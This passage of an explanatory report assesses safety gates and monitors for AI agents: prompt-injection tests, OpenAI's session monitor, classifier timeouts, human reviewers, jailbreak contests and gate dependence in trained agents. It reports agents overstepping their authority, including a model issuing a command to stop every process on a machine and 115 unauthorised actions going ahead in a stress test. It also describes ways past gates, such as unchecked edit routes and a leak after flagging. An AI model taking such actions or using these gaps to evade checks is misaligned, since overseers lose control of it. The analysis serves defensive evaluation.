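Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. With the classifier running, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average without it, about 2 in 2,160. The models stopped nearly all the attacks on their own, so the test could show almost no benefit from the gate. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeats of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the rule of three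 gives an upper limit on the success rate for new scenarios of about 4 per cent, rather than 0.4.

### Monitoring long-running agents at OpenAI

A check that reviews actions one at a time may pass every step of a sequence whose outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem with an internal model built to work alone for long periods. After seeing unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed, OpenAI paused access, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it and alert the user.

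To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. OpenAI made both judgements itself and published no counts.

The test used situations chosen because they had gone wrong before, and OpenAI notes that the model may not repeat its behaviour in a replay. Some of the improvement could therefore be regression to the mean, unless OpenAI counted only misaligned actions that recurred. Severity is also a matter of judgement. One miss that OpenAI classed as low severity was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it ran.

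The account gives no false-alarm rate. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less, so false alarms were presumably common enough to be a nuisance.

### When the gate itself fails

A controlled test normally assumes that the gate returns a verdict every time. In use, a check may time out, and the operator must decide in advance whether to pass or hold the output when that happens. Suppose 0.5 per cent of checks time out. If the software holds those outputs, a gate with a false-hold rate of 0.4 per cent will hold more than twice as many good outputs as its test suggested. If the software passes them, the average catch rate barely changes, but timeouts may be most frequent on long, complicated tasks, where errors are probably more common too.

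The software around a classifier can also fail to block an output that the classifier correctly flagged. During attack tests of an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, one participant seemed to have defeated them completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to an implementation error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. A replay of stored outputs would not have revealed this error, because it counts every flagged output as stopped.

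A gate may also return a confident verdict without the information it needs. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes guards for a system that answers refugees' questions in English and Farsi. Guards that could read only the text often approved claims they could not check, such as whether an aid organisation exists. To address this, Mozilla.ai let the guard search the web. In a demonstration with 35 participants, 90 per cent of verdicts were the same with and without the tools, and how often a guard used the tools depended heavily on its underlying model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about four tool calls per run, while GPT-5 Nano made about one in every five runs. An operator who gives a gate a tool should therefore log whether the gate uses it.

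Finally, some actions may never reach the gate. In Claude Code, Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without calling the classifier, reasoning that users can review and undo such edits. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises, second-hand, a stress test of 128 scenarios that varied the reach and risk of the agent's actions. Of 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority, 115 (81 per cent) went ahead. The published rates imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the classifier. Claude Opus labelled the actions, with human checks, and the scenarios were designed to be difficult, so the 81 per cent miss rate does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. The test does show that the miss rate of a whole system can be well above that of its classifier.

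### People who decide the held cases

When a gate defers to people, their mistakes affect how well it works. Anthropic studied how well people review an agent's actions. Its 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment and didn't know what the study was about. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands (143), while the classifier blocked 89 per cent (937). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, so having both check every command would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

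Workload seems to explain part of this. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. They also had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in this study, so the published results compare them only on how often they let dangerous ones through.

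Suppose a company sends all 961 holds from the last row of the first table to staff, who stop only 13.6 per cent of the wrong outputs among them. Of the 70 errors the gate caught, the staff stop about 10 and release the other 60. The gate caught 70 per cent of all errors, but the system as a whole stops only about 10 per cent, and the review takes 48 hours at three minutes per case. Real reviewers may do better, because they would know that the gate had picked out each case and because 7 per cent of their cases would be errors, far more than in an unfiltered stream of prompts. An operator can measure reviewers' accuracy by mixing known errors into the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers.

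Claude Code limits the workload by handing control to the user only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the run instead.

### How people and models adapt

Users who find a gate tiresome look for ways around it. Before the classifier became the default, Claude Code asked for permission before many actions, and users could write rules to skip these prompts. By June 2026, Anthropic found that 5 per cent of active command-line users had a rule allowing any command, and another 43 per cent had rules nearly as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A test of how carefully people answer the prompts would have missed these sessions. If false holds drive users to turn a gate off, they can weaken its protection.

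Attackers adapt by trying again. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking an unchanging version of its classifiers, with eight questions of increasing difficulty. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a single method that worked on every question. A test that ended after the fifth day would have missed all four. The participants had an automatic grader that real attackers would lack, and Anthropic could have updated the classifiers in normal use, so the timing is weak evidence of how long a deployed gate would last.

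Developers adapt their gates in turn, and then need fresh attacks to test the new version. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, shared some successful attacks on the Claude Code classifier with Anthropic and withheld others. Among the withheld attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the shared examples.

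A model trained behind a gate might also come to rely on it. Researchers have studied this question in reinforcement learning, where software agents learn by trial and error from rewards. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance...*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation. The gate, known as run-time assurance, replaced unsafe control signals with safe ones. The researchers then tested the agents with the gate on and off.

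Their answer to whether agents become dependent was "sometimes". These are the success rates for one type of gate and one learning algorithm, averaged over ten training runs:

| Task | Penalty when the gate steps in | Gate on | Gate off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
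| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents were less likely to depend on the gate when training penalised them each time it intervened, though the penalty did not always prevent dependence. Dependence also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so testing a single trained agent could easily give the wrong answer. Agents trained without a gate, but with a penalty for breaking the safety rules, were consistently among the best when tested without a gate.

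*Learning When to Act* (2026) also finds that removing a run-time gate harms simulated control systems. For one of them, a quadrotor drone, a measure of how far the system strayed from its target rose from 2.33 to 6.99. But the experiment removed the gate's interventions and the training penalty together, so the larger error could come from worse training, the loss of protection afterwards, or both. The experiment also doesn't show whether agents trained with the gate had come to depend on it.

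These agents are small controllers that take a few numbers as input, so the rates don't carry over to language models, but the same test can be used on them. A company that trains a model with its gate running can switch the gate off in a setting where mistakes do no harm, and compare the model with a version trained without the gate. If the gate-trained model makes more errors on its own, every timeout and unchecked route will do more harm than a test on the original model suggested.
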